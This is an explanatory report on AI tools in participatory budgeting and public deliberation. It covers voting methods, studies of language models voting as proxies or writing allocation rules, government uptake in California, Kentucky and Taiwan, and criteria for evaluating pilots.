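Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100. Six approve projects A, B and C, which cost 30 each, and the other four approve only D, which costs 35. Funding projects by vote count selects A, B and C for a total of 90. The remaining 10 can't cover D, so the four voters who approved it get nothing.

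Under equal shares, each voter starts with 10. In the simplest version of the method, the software finds the smallest maximum payment *ρ* that would cover each project's cost:

Σ min(*bᵢ*, *ρ*) = cost,

where the sum runs over the project's supporters and *bᵢ* is what supporter *i* has left. It funds the project with the lowest *ρ*, deducts the payments and repeats. A, B and C start with a *ρ* of 5 and D with 8.75, so A goes first (ahead of B and C by a tie-break).

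| Step | Left for each supporter of A, B and C | Left for each supporter of D |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| Fund A | 5 | 10 |
| Fund B | 0 | 10 |
| Fund D | 0 | 1.25 |

Nobody who supports C has any money left, so A, B and D win. The larger group gets two projects and the smaller group gets one. The Swiss city of Aarau used this method to choose the winners of its 2023 budget vote.

### Language-model voters in Zurich

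*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 180 university students who had voted in an online experiment. The students had an imaginary budget of 60,000 Swiss francs for 24 projects in Zurich, one for each combination of four districts, three categories (nature, culture and transport) and two prices. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 then each cast 180 votes on the same list.

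In the main test, everyone chose five projects. GPT-4 Turbo's collective ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.39 with the students' ranking, while LLaMA-2's was no better than random. The researchers then told the models each student's district and interests, taken from the student's survey answers, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's tau to 0.54. Even then, a typical GPT-4 Turbo ballot shared about two of its five projects with the ballot of the student it was imitating, compared with about one for two random ballots.

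The models' votes were also biased. Without a description of the voter, GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured transport, especially cycling, perhaps because of a stereotype about what students want. LLaMA-2 favoured cheap projects and projects for children. Adding the descriptions reduced these biases but created another. Students gave nearly half their votes to their own district and favourite category, and GPT-4 Turbo gave these an even larger share. Its votes were therefore more predictable than the students' and reflected less concern for the rest of the city.

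The models' votes also depended on how the projects were listed. Reversing the order of the projects reshuffled LLaMA-2's results, and reversing only their identification numbers moved some of GPT-4 Turbo's least popular projects up the ranking. The models didn't consistently favour the top of the list, so an organiser couldn't fix the problem by moving a few projects. Giving each agent a different random order and numbering would spread the effect across projects, but individual ballots would still partly reflect the layout. Reading the agents' explanations wouldn't reveal this, because Yang and colleagues found them convincing whichever order the projects were in.

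The simulated voters were also too alike. When voters could approve any number of projects, students chose from two to all 24, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly chose about five. Raising the models' randomness setting produced more varied ballots, but GPT-4 Turbo's results then matched the students' slightly less well. Asking it to reason about its interests before voting did not change its accuracy.

Both models have since been superseded, and their exact biases probably don't carry over to current ones. The lack of variety may be harder to fix. In the Korean survey simulation described earlier, when much newer models simulated people with similar traits, the answers were still far more alike than those of real people. No published work appears to compare the latest models with real budget ballots.

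### Votes for abstainers in Aarau

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI Voting*, asked whether AI votes could make up for low turnout. They used ballots and surveys from Aarau, where residents had chosen among 33 projects. The researchers simulated abstention by removing the ballots of voters whose survey answers suggested low political engagement, low trust or weak digital skills, then had language models vote in their place.

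The models were very poor at reproducing individual ballots. AI and human choices matched only 5.2% of the time on average, on a measure that compares projects in pairs, compared with 82.3% for votes between two candidates in American elections. The collective results matched much more closely, averaging 68.8% under equal shares and a similar proportional method, well above the figure for funding by vote count.

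The AI votes also brought results closer to those with full turnout. In one test, the researchers removed 126 less engaged people from a population of 252 and had AI vote on behalf of 94 of them. Under equal shares, this recovered up to 50% more of the lost similarity to the full-turnout result than AI votes on behalf of randomly chosen absentees did. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fair counting methods make a vote more resilient to AI errors.

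Much of that resilience comes from the counting method rather than the AI. Equal shares funds many cheap projects that need little support, so the same ones tend to win regardless of who votes. When the researchers removed 80% of Aarau's voters, 84% of the winning projects still won. The method also funds more projects than a vote count does, and its advantage shrank when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners. A close match in the final result is therefore weak evidence that the AI represented anyone well.

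Real abstainers would be harder to represent. The models used each person's answers to a detailed survey, including which kinds of projects they preferred, and leaving out those preferences reduced accuracy more than leaving out anything else. People who don't vote probably haven't filled in such a survey. The main models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, all now old, and even a conventional neural network predicted the ballots slightly better. Newer models might do better with the same survey, but they would still need people's answers.

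### When a proxy votes the wrong way

A result can be stable on average and still fail a particular group. In the ten-voter example, if one of D's four supporters is absent and an AI proxy wrongly approves A, B and C for that person, D's three remaining backers hold only 30 of the 35 they need. Equal shares then funds A and B and leaves 40 unspent. If the city spends the remainder by vote count, it funds C rather than D.

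Under equal shares, the minority gets a project, but a single wrong vote is enough to lose it. The same error makes no difference when the city funds projects by vote count alone, because project D loses anyway.

The outcome also depends on how the city spends leftover money. A common alternative, called "Add1", raises every voter's share by one unit at a time and recounts, stopping before the winners would cost more than the real budget. When the shares reach 12, D's three backers together have 36, and D wins after all. A city that plans to use proxies should test its complete counting rule, including how it spends leftover money.

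A mistaken proxy can be worse than no proxy. Suppose D cost 32 instead of 35, and its fourth supporter stayed at home without a proxy. The budget would be split nine ways, so D's other three supporters would hold 33.3 between them and could still pay for it. With the mistaken proxy, the budget would be split ten ways and they would hold only 30, too little to pay for D, which would again lose to C if the city spent the rest by vote count. The official record would also show ten votes out of ten, with no sign that one of D's supporters was missing.

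In a larger vote, such as Arbitrum's pool, a shared bias is more dangerous than a single mistake. With 1,000 voters in the same proportions, D would need 350 of its 400 supporters' votes, and would lose if proxies switched 51 of those votes to the majority and none the other way. If proxies are more alike than the people they represent, as in Zurich, they may well switch more votes towards popular projects than away from them.

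### Counting rules written by a model

AI could also choose the winning projects without casting any votes. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), Damle and Faltings tested this with three language models, using data from 24 small budgeting exercises with online workers. The models' choices exceeded the budget or broke the required format in about a quarter of cases. One spent only $137,000 of a $500,000 budget, while a simple algorithm spent $481,400.

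On average, the models achieved 67% of the algorithm's total voter satisfaction when they saw the votes, and 68% when they saw only the voters' age, sex and education. Damle and Faltings take this as a sign that models can infer what a community wants, but the models may instead have made poor use of the votes. A city that has the ballots has no reason to replace a reliable algorithm with a model that does about as well without the ballots as with them.

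In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) had GPT-4o mini write short programs that score projects. Ordinary software then used the scores to decide which projects to fund. The researchers ran each program on past elections, kept the best ones, and asked the model to combine or modify them. They used 137 elections for this search and 480 others for testing. The elections were from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands.

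They judged each rule on utility and fairness. One version of utility adds up the cost of the winning projects each voter approved, across all voters, and divides the total by the highest possible total. In the ten-voter example, funding A, B and C gives 6 × 90 = 540, the maximum, so it scores 1. Funding A, B and D gives 6 × 60 + 4 × 35 = 500, so it scores 0.93.

The fairness score is an average over every set of projects that some group of voters all approve and could afford with its share of the budget. Each set contributes the percentage of its value that the worst-served member of the group received, capped at 100%. The example has seven such sets: A, B and C separately, the three pairs they form, and D. Choosing A, B and C satisfies six of the seven and scores 0.86, while choosing A, B and D scores 1.

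These are the average results for the 225 test elections with at least 1,000 voters and simple approval ballots:

| Rule | Utility | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Equal shares, leftover money unspent | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Equal shares, leftover money spent (best version) | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Rule written by the model | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The model's rule is much fairer than the vote count. Compared with a complete version of equal shares, it gains a little utility but loses slightly more fairness, although it was marginally better on both in smaller elections. This is a good result for an automated search with an old, cheap model, but not a strong reason for a city to change its rule.

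An average can also hide what happens to a minority. One of the published rules gives each project the score

√(share of voters who approve) / (1 + cost/budget).

In the ten-voter example, A, B and C each score √0.6/1.3 = 0.60, and D scores √0.4/1.35 = 0.47. The rule therefore funds A, B and C, as a vote count does, and D's supporters get nothing. Equal shares has mathematical guarantees for groups like theirs, whereas the search selected rules only for their average performance in past elections.

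One clear advantage of a written rule over an AI voter is that residents and officials can read it, test it on examples like this one, and reject it before anyone votes. The model also takes no part in the count.

### Why old ballots are not a pilot

Testing a method on old ballots is an easy way to rule out bad ideas. Success is weaker evidence, because changing the process would change the ballots. Aarau promoted equal shares while residents were still developing their ideas, so they could propose cheaper projects that a small group could afford. People in a city that funds projects by vote count have less reason to do so. Rerunning their ballots under a new rule can't show which projects they would have proposed or how they would have voted.

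The Aarau data also don't show how people would respond to an AI proxy, because nobody there had to decide whether to accept one, check its ballot or live with a project it had helped to choose. Some residents abstain on purpose, and Majumdar and colleagues accept that these people may not want AI representation. Everyone in the data had voted, so it could not be used to estimate how many people would refuse.

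A small pilot could answer some of these questions without putting money at risk. A city could invite people who missed the last vote, have an agent prepare a ballot for each of them, and ask them to complete their own before seeing it. It could count only the ballots people filled in themselves. To test a shortlisting tool, officials could keep its ranking hidden while they review every proposal as usual, then check which of the projects they approved the tool would have cut.

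## What authorities did with the results

A participatory budgeting vote normally decides which projects a city pays for, but most of the other exercises described so far only produced advice. An authority can receive advice, cite it, change a draft plan because of it, or make a decision it would not otherwise have made. Receiving and citing advice leave an obvious record, but it is much harder to establish that advice changed a decision, because officials often credit the public for things they were already doing.

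Authorities seem to have received the results of several pilots without acting on them. No public account appears to link the assemblies in Esch-sur-Alzette and at MIT, or Washington's public meeting, to a later decision. There is more evidence of what followed the pilots in California, Bowling Green and Taiwan.

### Nineteen options after the Los Angeles fires

*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that in October 2026 California credited the Los Angeles fire engagement with "19 recommendations for government action". That description is generous, because the 19 were policy options that specialists in policy and disaster relief developed from residents' comments using generative AI, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*. Residents then voted on the options, and the five with the highest average support became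 an action plan.

The state published a list of official responses to each of the five. Some of these responses had begun before 16 July 2025, when the governor was still inviting residents to join the voting phase.

| Priority | Average support | Main responses listed | Under way before the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bury power lines | 92% | Executive order to speed up the work | Yes, from March 2025 |
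| Improve water systems for firefighting | 87% | Full reservoirs, a planned fire-code change | No dates given |
| Communication networks that survive phone failures | 86% | Review of emergency alerts, more training | No dates given |
| Catalogue of financial support | 82% | Federal aid, mortgage relief | Mortgage fund, yes |
| Staff teams to help with permits | 82% | One-stop centres, AI checks of building plans | AI checks, yes |

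The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Legislative Report* (2025) says that the action plan "prompted" infrastructure improvements and financial support. The plan can't have prompted an order signed in March, because it came later. Residents' earlier comments, which the state collected from mid-March to 16 May, could have influenced the permit software and the mortgage fund. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom invites LA Fire survivors to continue shaping rebuilding efforts* (2025) presents both as responses to those comments. But officials could easily have known without a consultation that people whose homes had burned down wanted money and faster permits.

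Other bodies also pushed for some of the same changes. PBS SoCal reported that an expert commission set up by a county supervisor recommended upgrading water systems. The commission's final recommendations came in June 2025, according to Legal Planet's *Here's How the Palisades and Altadena Can Rebuild Better* (2025). On emergency alerts, LAist describes county supervisors responding to a separate report on what went wrong during the fires.

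Two of the state's responses don't match what residents voted for. Residents wanted communication networks that keep working when phone masts fail, but the state listed better-worded and better-targeted alerts. They also wanted a catalogue of financial support. The state listed $3 billion in federal aid and loans, along with plans to help people find services, but no catalogue. The aid may well help residents more than a catalogue would, but it isn't evidence that anyone acted on the proposal.

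The Los Angeles results were received and widely cited, but the published record doesn't show that they changed a decision. Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, is more positive and sees a "developing connection" between public opinion and government action. He also calls for independent evaluation and for tracking the effect on policy over time. According to a note on an article by Marino and Weinberg, he helped design the programme, so he is not an outside evaluator himself.

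### What became of state employees' ideas

The state told employees that it would review each idea and that innovation teams would turn the ideas into action plans. But Thai, Vang and Yan write in *Turning Engaged California ideas into future state projects* that the state had "no shared way to review ideas" when the engagement ended. All three are state employees who joined the Governor's Innovation Fellows, a six-month training programme. Their team developed a framework that weighs an idea's public value against its readiness and the work it would take, and tested it on some of the ideas that had attracted the most interest. The framework suggests which ideas deserve more research but doesn't commit anyone to carrying them out.

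The California Office of Data and Innovation says employees' ideas are "already informing real programs". Its examples include the Fellows programme and results.ca.gov, a website that lists the state's achievements. The governor had created the programme in July 2025, in the same executive order that told the Office to ask employees for ideas. The first Fellows started that August, six months before the Office published its report on the engagement.

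Similarly, a San Francisco Chronicle column lists faster hiring among the employee recommendations that the state is acting on, but ACSS notes that the July order had already told agencies to streamline hiring. Employees therefore didn't put the subject on the agenda, though they may have helped officials see which steps cause the delays.

Two later steps are better evidence that the state acted on the results. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *State employees share ideas on making California government more efficient* (2026) says the engagement revealed a need for somewhere to share ideas, which led to a new network for state employees. The third group of Fellows is also updating documents for small businesses and firms owned by disabled veterans that deal with the state. Thai and colleagues present that project as an example of their approach, but they don't identify which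 comments led to it. Both are modest results from more than 2,600 ideas, although large changes to a bureaucracy would take longer to appear.

### The report on AI priorities

California published the results of its statewide engagement on AI on 13 October 2026. Participants most strongly supported making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how AI can be used safely. The governor's office said the recommendations would help guide policy and add to a framework of laws that the state had already passed.

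The timing makes any effect hard to isolate. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after vetoing tougher rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, his office announced the next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Those steps came five weeks after the public report, but they more likely followed from the September order than from the report. Officials could read residents' comments from May onwards, so the comments may have influenced the order, but nothing published shows that they did.

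None of the laws named in the October announcement deals mainly with the energy or water that data centres use. If the state now acts on that subject and cites particular findings from the engagement, that will be stronger evidence that it used the results than another safety rule would be.

### AB 2103 puts the programme into law

California's one clear decision after the pilots was to keep the programme. CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) records that the bill became law on 19 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026) gives the Assembly's final vote as 79 to 0. The law makes Engaged California a permanent part of the Office of Data and Innovation from 1 January 2027.

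The law making the programme permanent probably would not have passed without the pilots. *Assembly Third Reading AB 2103* (California State Assembly, 2026), a legislative analysis, cites both the fire and employee engagements, and legislators would have had little reason to make an untested programme permanent. But the law adopts only the method and none of the participants' recommendations. The programme was already running under the governor's authority, so the main practical change is that a later governor can't simply abolish it.

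The law doesn't guarantee that the state will hold another deliberation. The Office must run one only if two conditions are met:

- The leader of either legislative chamber, or the Secretary of Government Operations, chooses a topic.
- The legislature or another state body provides the money, or the governor has declared a state of emergency.

In an earlier version, the Office would have chosen the topics itself. Giving that choice to people with more power should make someone more likely to act on the results, but it also lets them avoid awkward subjects. Outside organisations can help fund the programme, but funders can't help choose a topic or take part in the deliberation.

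Nobody has to follow the recommendations or explain why they rejected them, but the Office must report to legislators every year on whether the state carried out earlier recommendations and whether doing so improved the problem. These reports would be the first regular record of the programme's uptake, and would be more useful if they also noted what agencies had already planned before each deliberation. The Office must also report whether participants met certain criteria, but this requirement may not work as intended because the law's cross-reference leads to a clause about keeping the platform up to date, not the one about recruiting a diverse group.

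### From votes to a local plan in Bowling Green

In Bowling Green, the results went into work already under way on Warren County's comprehensive plan for its 2027 planning cycle. The plan guides later decisions on zoning and public investment. By April 2026, the team working on the results had sorted residents' ideas under the seven headings local planners use: economy, land use, infrastructure, transport, housing, community facilities, and natural and cultural resources.

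Neither the votes nor Google's summaries could do this alone, so the team had to decide where each cluster of ideas belonged, even though many fitted several headings. A new footpath to a school, for example, could count as transport or as a community facility. The team also created a "consensus index" to show how evenly support or opposition was spread across groups of voters, and used it to separate ideas that people broadly liked from those they broadly disliked and those that divided them. The overall 80% agreement figure does not account for differences between groups.

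The team also combined the votes with proposals from groups of local leaders and paid special attention to ideas that appeared in both. Representatives of several of those groups then joined the committee that checks the interpretation. This gives the plan support from people who can help carry it out, but ideas that were popular with residents and missing from the leaders' proposals may have received less attention. It will also be harder to tell whether a priority in the finished plan came from the public.

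Sorting the votes by subject showed some trade-offs that were not visible in the headline figures. Residents broadly supported cycle lanes and trails, but less so when a project needed large tax increases or took space from cars. They agreed on the need for affordable housing but disagreed about rent regulation and other ways of providing it. They also disliked the idea of branding the city as an "AI capital".

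The exercise has therefore affected the material the county will use to write its plan, but the vision and goals were still to come in April. Any plan for a fast-growing county would cover traffic, drainage and housing, so finding these in the final version would be weak evidence that the county used the results. Stronger evidence would be the county dropping something its leaders had wanted because residents opposed it.

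### Taiwan's longer record

Taiwan was already using Polis a decade ago, before language models were in common use. In the mid-2010s, volunteer technologists worked with the government to develop vTaiwan, a process in which residents, companies and officials discussed proposed rules online and in public meetings.

Its best-known case is the 2015 conversation about Uber. The following year, the transport ministry created a category of taxi that passengers could book through an app. Taxi drivers were protesting and regulators were already fining Uber, so the government would have had to act anyway. The conversation is more likely to have influenced the content of the rules than the decision to make them.

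A vTaiwan discussion about selling alcohol online also produced proposals that participants could accept, but these appear never to have become law. vTaiwan's results weren't binding in either case. With Uber, a ministry had an urgent problem and could change its own regulations, whereas online alcohol sales needed parliament to amend a law.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned a later exercise on generative AI in 2023. The question was very broad, and the exercise was not tied to a particular decision. Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance* reports that 403 people cast 8,591 votes on Polis. Two workshops followed, mostly with people who had a background in technology, and AI tools transcribed and summarised the discussions. Workshop participants called for more training, support for industries that AI would disrupt, and clear regulation. Participedia describes the exercise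 as a foundation for future policy but names no rule that came from it.

In 2024, the ministry asked a narrower question about harmful information online. About 450 people discussed it on Stanford's deliberation platform, and that July parliament passed an anti-fraud law that makes online platforms check who is paying for advertisements. This is one of the closest links between an AI-supported deliberation and a law. But fraudulent advertising was already a major political issue in Taiwan, so the participants may have strengthened the case for a law the government wanted anyway.

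### Who can check the tools

An authority that wants to use public input may be unable to check how an AI tool has processed it. Weinberg argued in 2026 that most public bodies lack staff who can buy, test and oversee these systems. They write loose specifications, which suppliers interpret to suit themselves, and sign contracts whose accountability clauses don't work in practice. They also routinely give up the right to audit the software or fail to use that right properly. Hiring better staff is difficult because public recruitment and pay aren't designed to attract them. Weinberg names no contracts, so his account doesn't show how often these failures occur.

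Relying on suppliers is another risk because a company can withdraw its product, alter its terms or change how the software works. The Los Angeles vote ran on a platform called Ethelo, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation. Bowling Green's summaries depended on Google's models. If a supplier updates a model between two consultations, a theme could become more prominent in the results even though public opinion hasn't changed. An authority could detect this by running the old comments through the new version, but only if it had kept them and still had someone who knew how.

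These tools have no common standard, whereas election technology has international monitoring norms. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether each tool preserves rare and dissenting views as well as people do, and would bar any tool that fails. Few published evaluations contain enough information to apply this rule. The Scottish evaluation shows how often Consult missed rare themes, but not how often a second reviewer would have missed them.

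These weaknesses aren't universal. The British government built Consult itself, and California's data office has its own engineers. California has also released the raw data from its AI engagement for independent analysis, according to Government Technology. But AB 2103 doesn't require an independent test. It only requires the Office of Data and Innovation to report which platform it used and why.

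Weinberg recommends publicly governed, open-source platforms, which would reduce dependence on suppliers and let anyone inspect the code. But someone still has to inspect it, and the bug in how Polis chose statements lasted more than a year even though Polis is open source.

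## How to judge a pilot's findings

Without access to a pilot's software, a reader can still check who took part, what the organisers compared the AI with, what they measured, who measured it, and whether anyone else could repeat the result. Findings from an unrepresentative group apply to fewer people, and findings that lack a comparison or rely on a weak measure show less about the AI.

### Who took part

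Suppose 10% of a town's residents join an online consultation, and 80% of them support a plan. Those supporters make up 8% of the town. If nobody else supports the plan, total support is 8%, and if everybody else does, it is 98%. In general, when a share *r* of the population takes part and a share *a* of those people agree, the share of the whole population that agrees lies between

*ra* and *ra* + (1 − *r*).

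The distance between the limits is 1 − *r*, the share of people who stayed away, so the limits remain far apart when participants are a small share of the population, even if there are many of them. *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*, by Marino and Weinberg, reports that California invited more than 247,000 state employees to its engagement on government efficiency and that 1,469 of them (0.6%) left comments. If 80% of the commenters had backed a proposal, support among all the invited employees could have been anywhere from 0.5% to 99.9%.

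Neither extreme is likely, but the limits show how much a claim about the public depends on assumptions about people who did not take part. In the town, the plan has majority support only if at least 47% of non-participants also back it (42/90). An earlier poll could help a reader judge whether that is plausible. If it gave good reason to think that between 40% and 70% of non-participants back the plan, total support would lie between 44% and 71%.

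Random recruitment stops enthusiasts and campaigners from taking most of the places, because nobody can join without an invitation. But most invited people decline. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, found a median acceptance rate of 4% among 343 cases in an OECD dataset, and a rate below 11% in nine cases out of ten. About half of the dataset has no acceptance rate, and organisers count acceptance in different ways. Britain's 2017 assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the lottery, so its rate could be 55% or 23%.

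When only 4% of invited people accept, the worst-case limits are wider than in the town. Inviting people at random makes moderate assumptions about those who are absent easier to believe, but those assumptions are still needed. Results from small groups also vary by chance. The median assembly in the dataset had 40 members, and if 60% of the population supports a policy, support in a random group of that size will usually fall between 45% and 75%.

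Weighting corrects for traits that the organisers recorded. Suppose half the town is under 40, but only 20% of participants are. If 50% of the younger participants and 87.5% of the older ones support the plan, the raw figure is 80%. Weighting each age group by its share of the town reduces it to 69%. This works only if the younger people who joined think like those who didn't. Weights can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as how much someone enjoys public meetings or trusts AI. Trust may matter a lot in AI pilots, because sceptics were especially reluctant to join in a German survey cited by Sharoff. Weighting also suits surveys better than assemblies. Spada and Peixoto point out that counting some assembly members' votes more than others' would change what people accept as a legitimate decision.

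The most direct remedy is to survey people who didn't take part. If the town puts the same question to a random sample of non-participants and half of them support the plan, the estimate for the whole town is 53% (8% + 0.9 × 50%). Some people will ignore this survey too. If only 80% answer and half of the respondents support the plan, support across the town could be anywhere from 44% to 62%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is still much narrower than 8% to 98%. The survey can't show what non-participants would have thought after a discussion, so its results are best compared with participants' opinions before theirs began.

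### What the organisers compared the AI with

Many pilots measure opinions before and after an event. Any change combines the effects of the AI, the discussion, the briefing materials, the news and answering the same question twice.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, separated some of these effects in an experiment with 1,173 recruited Americans. Groups of three discussed a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, each person spent seven minutes on one of three randomly assigned tasks: answering a chatbot's questions about their views, writing a response to similar questions by themselves, or watching an unrelated video.

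| Preparation | Average change of opinion while preparing | Average change by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Written questions | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

These figures are points on a seven-point scale and count changes in either direction. People who used the chatbot changed their answers by 0.73 points, but people who had watched the video changed theirs just as much. If everyone had used the chatbot, the organisers might well have credited it with that change. The change of 0.42 points during preparation wasn't all due to the chatbot either, because people changed their answers by 0.24 points after a video unrelated to the policy.

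The chatbot seemed to improve the discussions. About 62% of the groups that used it scored above the median video group on an index of discussion quality, which covers things like giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Groups that answered the written questions did no better than the video groups. Without the written-question groups, nobody could have told whether the improvement came from the AI or just from stopping to think.

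The researchers also checked who dropped out. About 80% of the 1,465 people they recruited finished the study, and dropout was similar in all three conditions. If more people had dropped out when using the chatbot, those who stayed might have been unusually patient, and their discussions might have been better for that reason.

A fuller test would randomly assign groups to four conditions, with the same question, information and time limit in each.

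| Condition | What a comparison with the AI groups shows |
|---|---|
| No help | Whether the AI improves on an ordinary discussion |
| A simple tool without AI, such as a speaking queue or printed questions | Whether the task needs AI |
| A trained human | Whether the AI can do a professional's job |
| AI | – |

The condition in which a human does the AI's job is the one researchers most often leave out or weaken. The Habermas Machine, for example, was compared with amateurs. Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitators in their charity experiments because professionals are too expensive for five-minute chats and differ from one another. Cost is a fair reason if the realistic alternative to an AI facilitator is no facilitator. The differences between professionals are a weaker reason, since researchers can divide the groups among several of them.

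A pilot's apparent benefit can depend on what it is compared with. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes an experiment on two-party disputes in which 47% of disputes ended without a settlement when an AI mediated, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. The AI's advantage is 11 percentage points over human mediators but only seven over no mediator. With 55 AI-mediated disputes and 50 human-mediated ones, even the 11-point gap could easily be due to chance.

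Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they start, so that they can't pick one afterwards that looks good by luck. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), which proposes a test with trained human moderators, recommends registering the hypotheses, measures and analysis in advance. It also recommends hiding from participants whether a person or an AI is mediating, where feasible, and checking afterwards whether they could tell.

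Such a test needs many groups. When each group experiences only one condition, the number needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = 2 × (2.8 / *d*)²,

where *d* is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the groups' scores. For a *d* of 0.4, that is 98 groups per condition, or 392 for all four. The number refers to groups rather than people because members influence one another, so six people at one table don't provide six separate results. Few cities could organise 392 groups, but several could follow the same plan and combine their data.

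### Which outcomes count most

Some outcomes can look good even if the AI contributed nothing or did harm. This table ranks five of them from weakest to strongest evidence.

| Outcome | Typical evidence | What else could explain a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "I felt heard" | A pleasant or flattering experience |
| Endorsement | "I approve of this statement" | Vague wording, or a wish to finish |
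| Blind check | Participants find their own point in an unlabelled text | Generous readers |
| Stability | Opinions or approval persist weeks later | Lasting influence from a biased tool |
| Uptake | A traceable change in an official decision | An authority that wanted the change anyway |

Satisfaction comes last because people can feel included even when participation is no more equal, as the charity experiments showed. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, add that users may prefer being agreed with to being challenged. They cite experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. A fall in self-ratings can also accompany a useful change. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who answered the written questions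 rated their own understanding of the policy lower than the video watchers rated theirs, which the researchers interpret as a loss of overconfidence.

Endorsement is slightly stronger evidence because it concerns a particular text, which people can reject. But an approval rate means little without a comparison. Suppose 85% of the people at a table approve the AI summary of their discussion. Organisers could then show them another table's summary of the same topic. If 80% approve that one too, most of the approval doesn't depend on how well the AI captured their own discussion.

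In a blind check, each participant writes down the point they most want the final text to include before the discussion starts. Afterwards, they read the AI's text and one by a person, in random order and without labels, and mark whether their point is present, distorted or missing in each. The organisers should report the results separately for people with minority views. If 88 of 90 people in the majority find their point but only two of the 10 in the minority do, the overall rate is still 90%.

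*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a study that came close to this test. In it, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, then rated how well an AI summary of other people's opinions represented their own. The ratings therefore show whether a summary happened to cover views like the rater's, not whether it preserved what a contributor had said.

Asking participants again after several weeks shows whether an effect outlasts the mood of the event. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who had used the chatbot initially reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than people who had watched the video. That advantage was no longer detectable after the group discussion, although the whole session lasted only about half an hour. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* advise agreeing on dates for contacting members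 again. A follow-up needs the same comparison groups as the original test. It also needs a high response rate, because people who enjoyed the event may be more willing to reply.

Uptake is the hardest of the five measures to achieve, and the only one that shows the process had an effect beyond its participants. An authority can make uptake easier to trace by publishing a dated draft of its decision before it sees the results. The OECD expects an authority to accept each recommendation or explain publicly why not, and then to report on progress. The other measures are still necessary because an AI summary may leave out a minority's objection, and that error does more harm if the government acts on the summary.

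### Who did the measuring

Researchers increasingly use language models to score discussions and summaries because human raters are slow and expensive, but the models' scores can differ a lot from people's. In the 2025 study, language models rated summaries using the same opinions and instructions as the human raters, and the correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect. A smaller model trained on human ratings reached about 0.48. Part of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between people, which the study can't measure because only one person rated each pairing of an opinion with a summary. Newer models may also do better.

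Models can favour their own work when they act as judges. In the simulated debates in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, GPT-6-sol scored its own justifications 2.75 out of 3, while other judges gave them 1.95. The study therefore used judges from other companies. But on almost every measure of quality, even those judges scored debates at least as highly when no agent changed its mind as when some did. So a high score for respectful, well-justified argument is not evidence that anyone was open to persuasion.

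Li and colleagues used the same model, Google's Gemma 4, as both the chatbot and the judge. The judge scored messages written by people, but it could have favoured people who had picked up the chatbot's way of arguing. The researchers compared its scores with those of another Google model, had people check a random sample of 108 messages, and reported high reliability. A judge from another company would have been a stronger check, especially since two AI judges disagreed sharply about Habermolt's most specific statements.

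Funders or governments would also create a longer-term risk by requiring a minimum score. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) warns that such a threshold can change what people count as good deliberation. Developers would have a reason to train tools to produce high-scoring discussions, and a blunt complaint from someone who can't phrase it as a careful argument might lower the score.

Human evaluators can have interests of their own. The OECD considers evaluators independent if they have no conflict of interest on the policy issue, took no part in designing or running the process, and don't answer to the people who did. Public employees can qualify. In the OECD's 2020 review of deliberative processes, only 7% had an independent evaluation, while 67% relied on reports by the members themselves.

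A reviewer's or publisher's involvement in a pilot can be hard to spot. When Carnegie published Weinberg's mostly positive review of Engaged California, its author note didn't mention that he had helped design the programme. Carnegie had also worked with the governor's office to develop the platform, according to Noema's *Strengthening The Connective Tissue Of Democracy*. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, was another partner, so Noema isn't a neutral source either. By contrast, The Democracy Column disclosed in the subtitle of *Lessons of a Small, New Democracy Tool* that its columnist had advised the state.

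Weinberg's review can still be right even though he was involved in the pilot. He criticised the pilot for not reaching a truly representative mix of people and thought its short written format unsuitable for difficult trade-offs, and a designer has little reason to exaggerate such faults. His view that the pilot turned public input into government action needs more outside support because it reflects well on his own work. Marino and Weinberg write that outside scholars evaluate each engagement, but they don't name the scholars or give their findings.

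Reports by suppliers, sponsors and designers are often the only source for basic facts, such as how many people the organisers invited, which prompts they used and how many posts they removed. California's account of the labels its model got wrong is useful because the people who ran the analysis wrote it. Insiders can also publish unwelcome results. Google DeepMind researchers reported that facilitators using a Google model had shifted charitable donations without improving agreement. A reader can reasonably accept an insider's counts and description of methods while looking for separate evidence that the tool worked.

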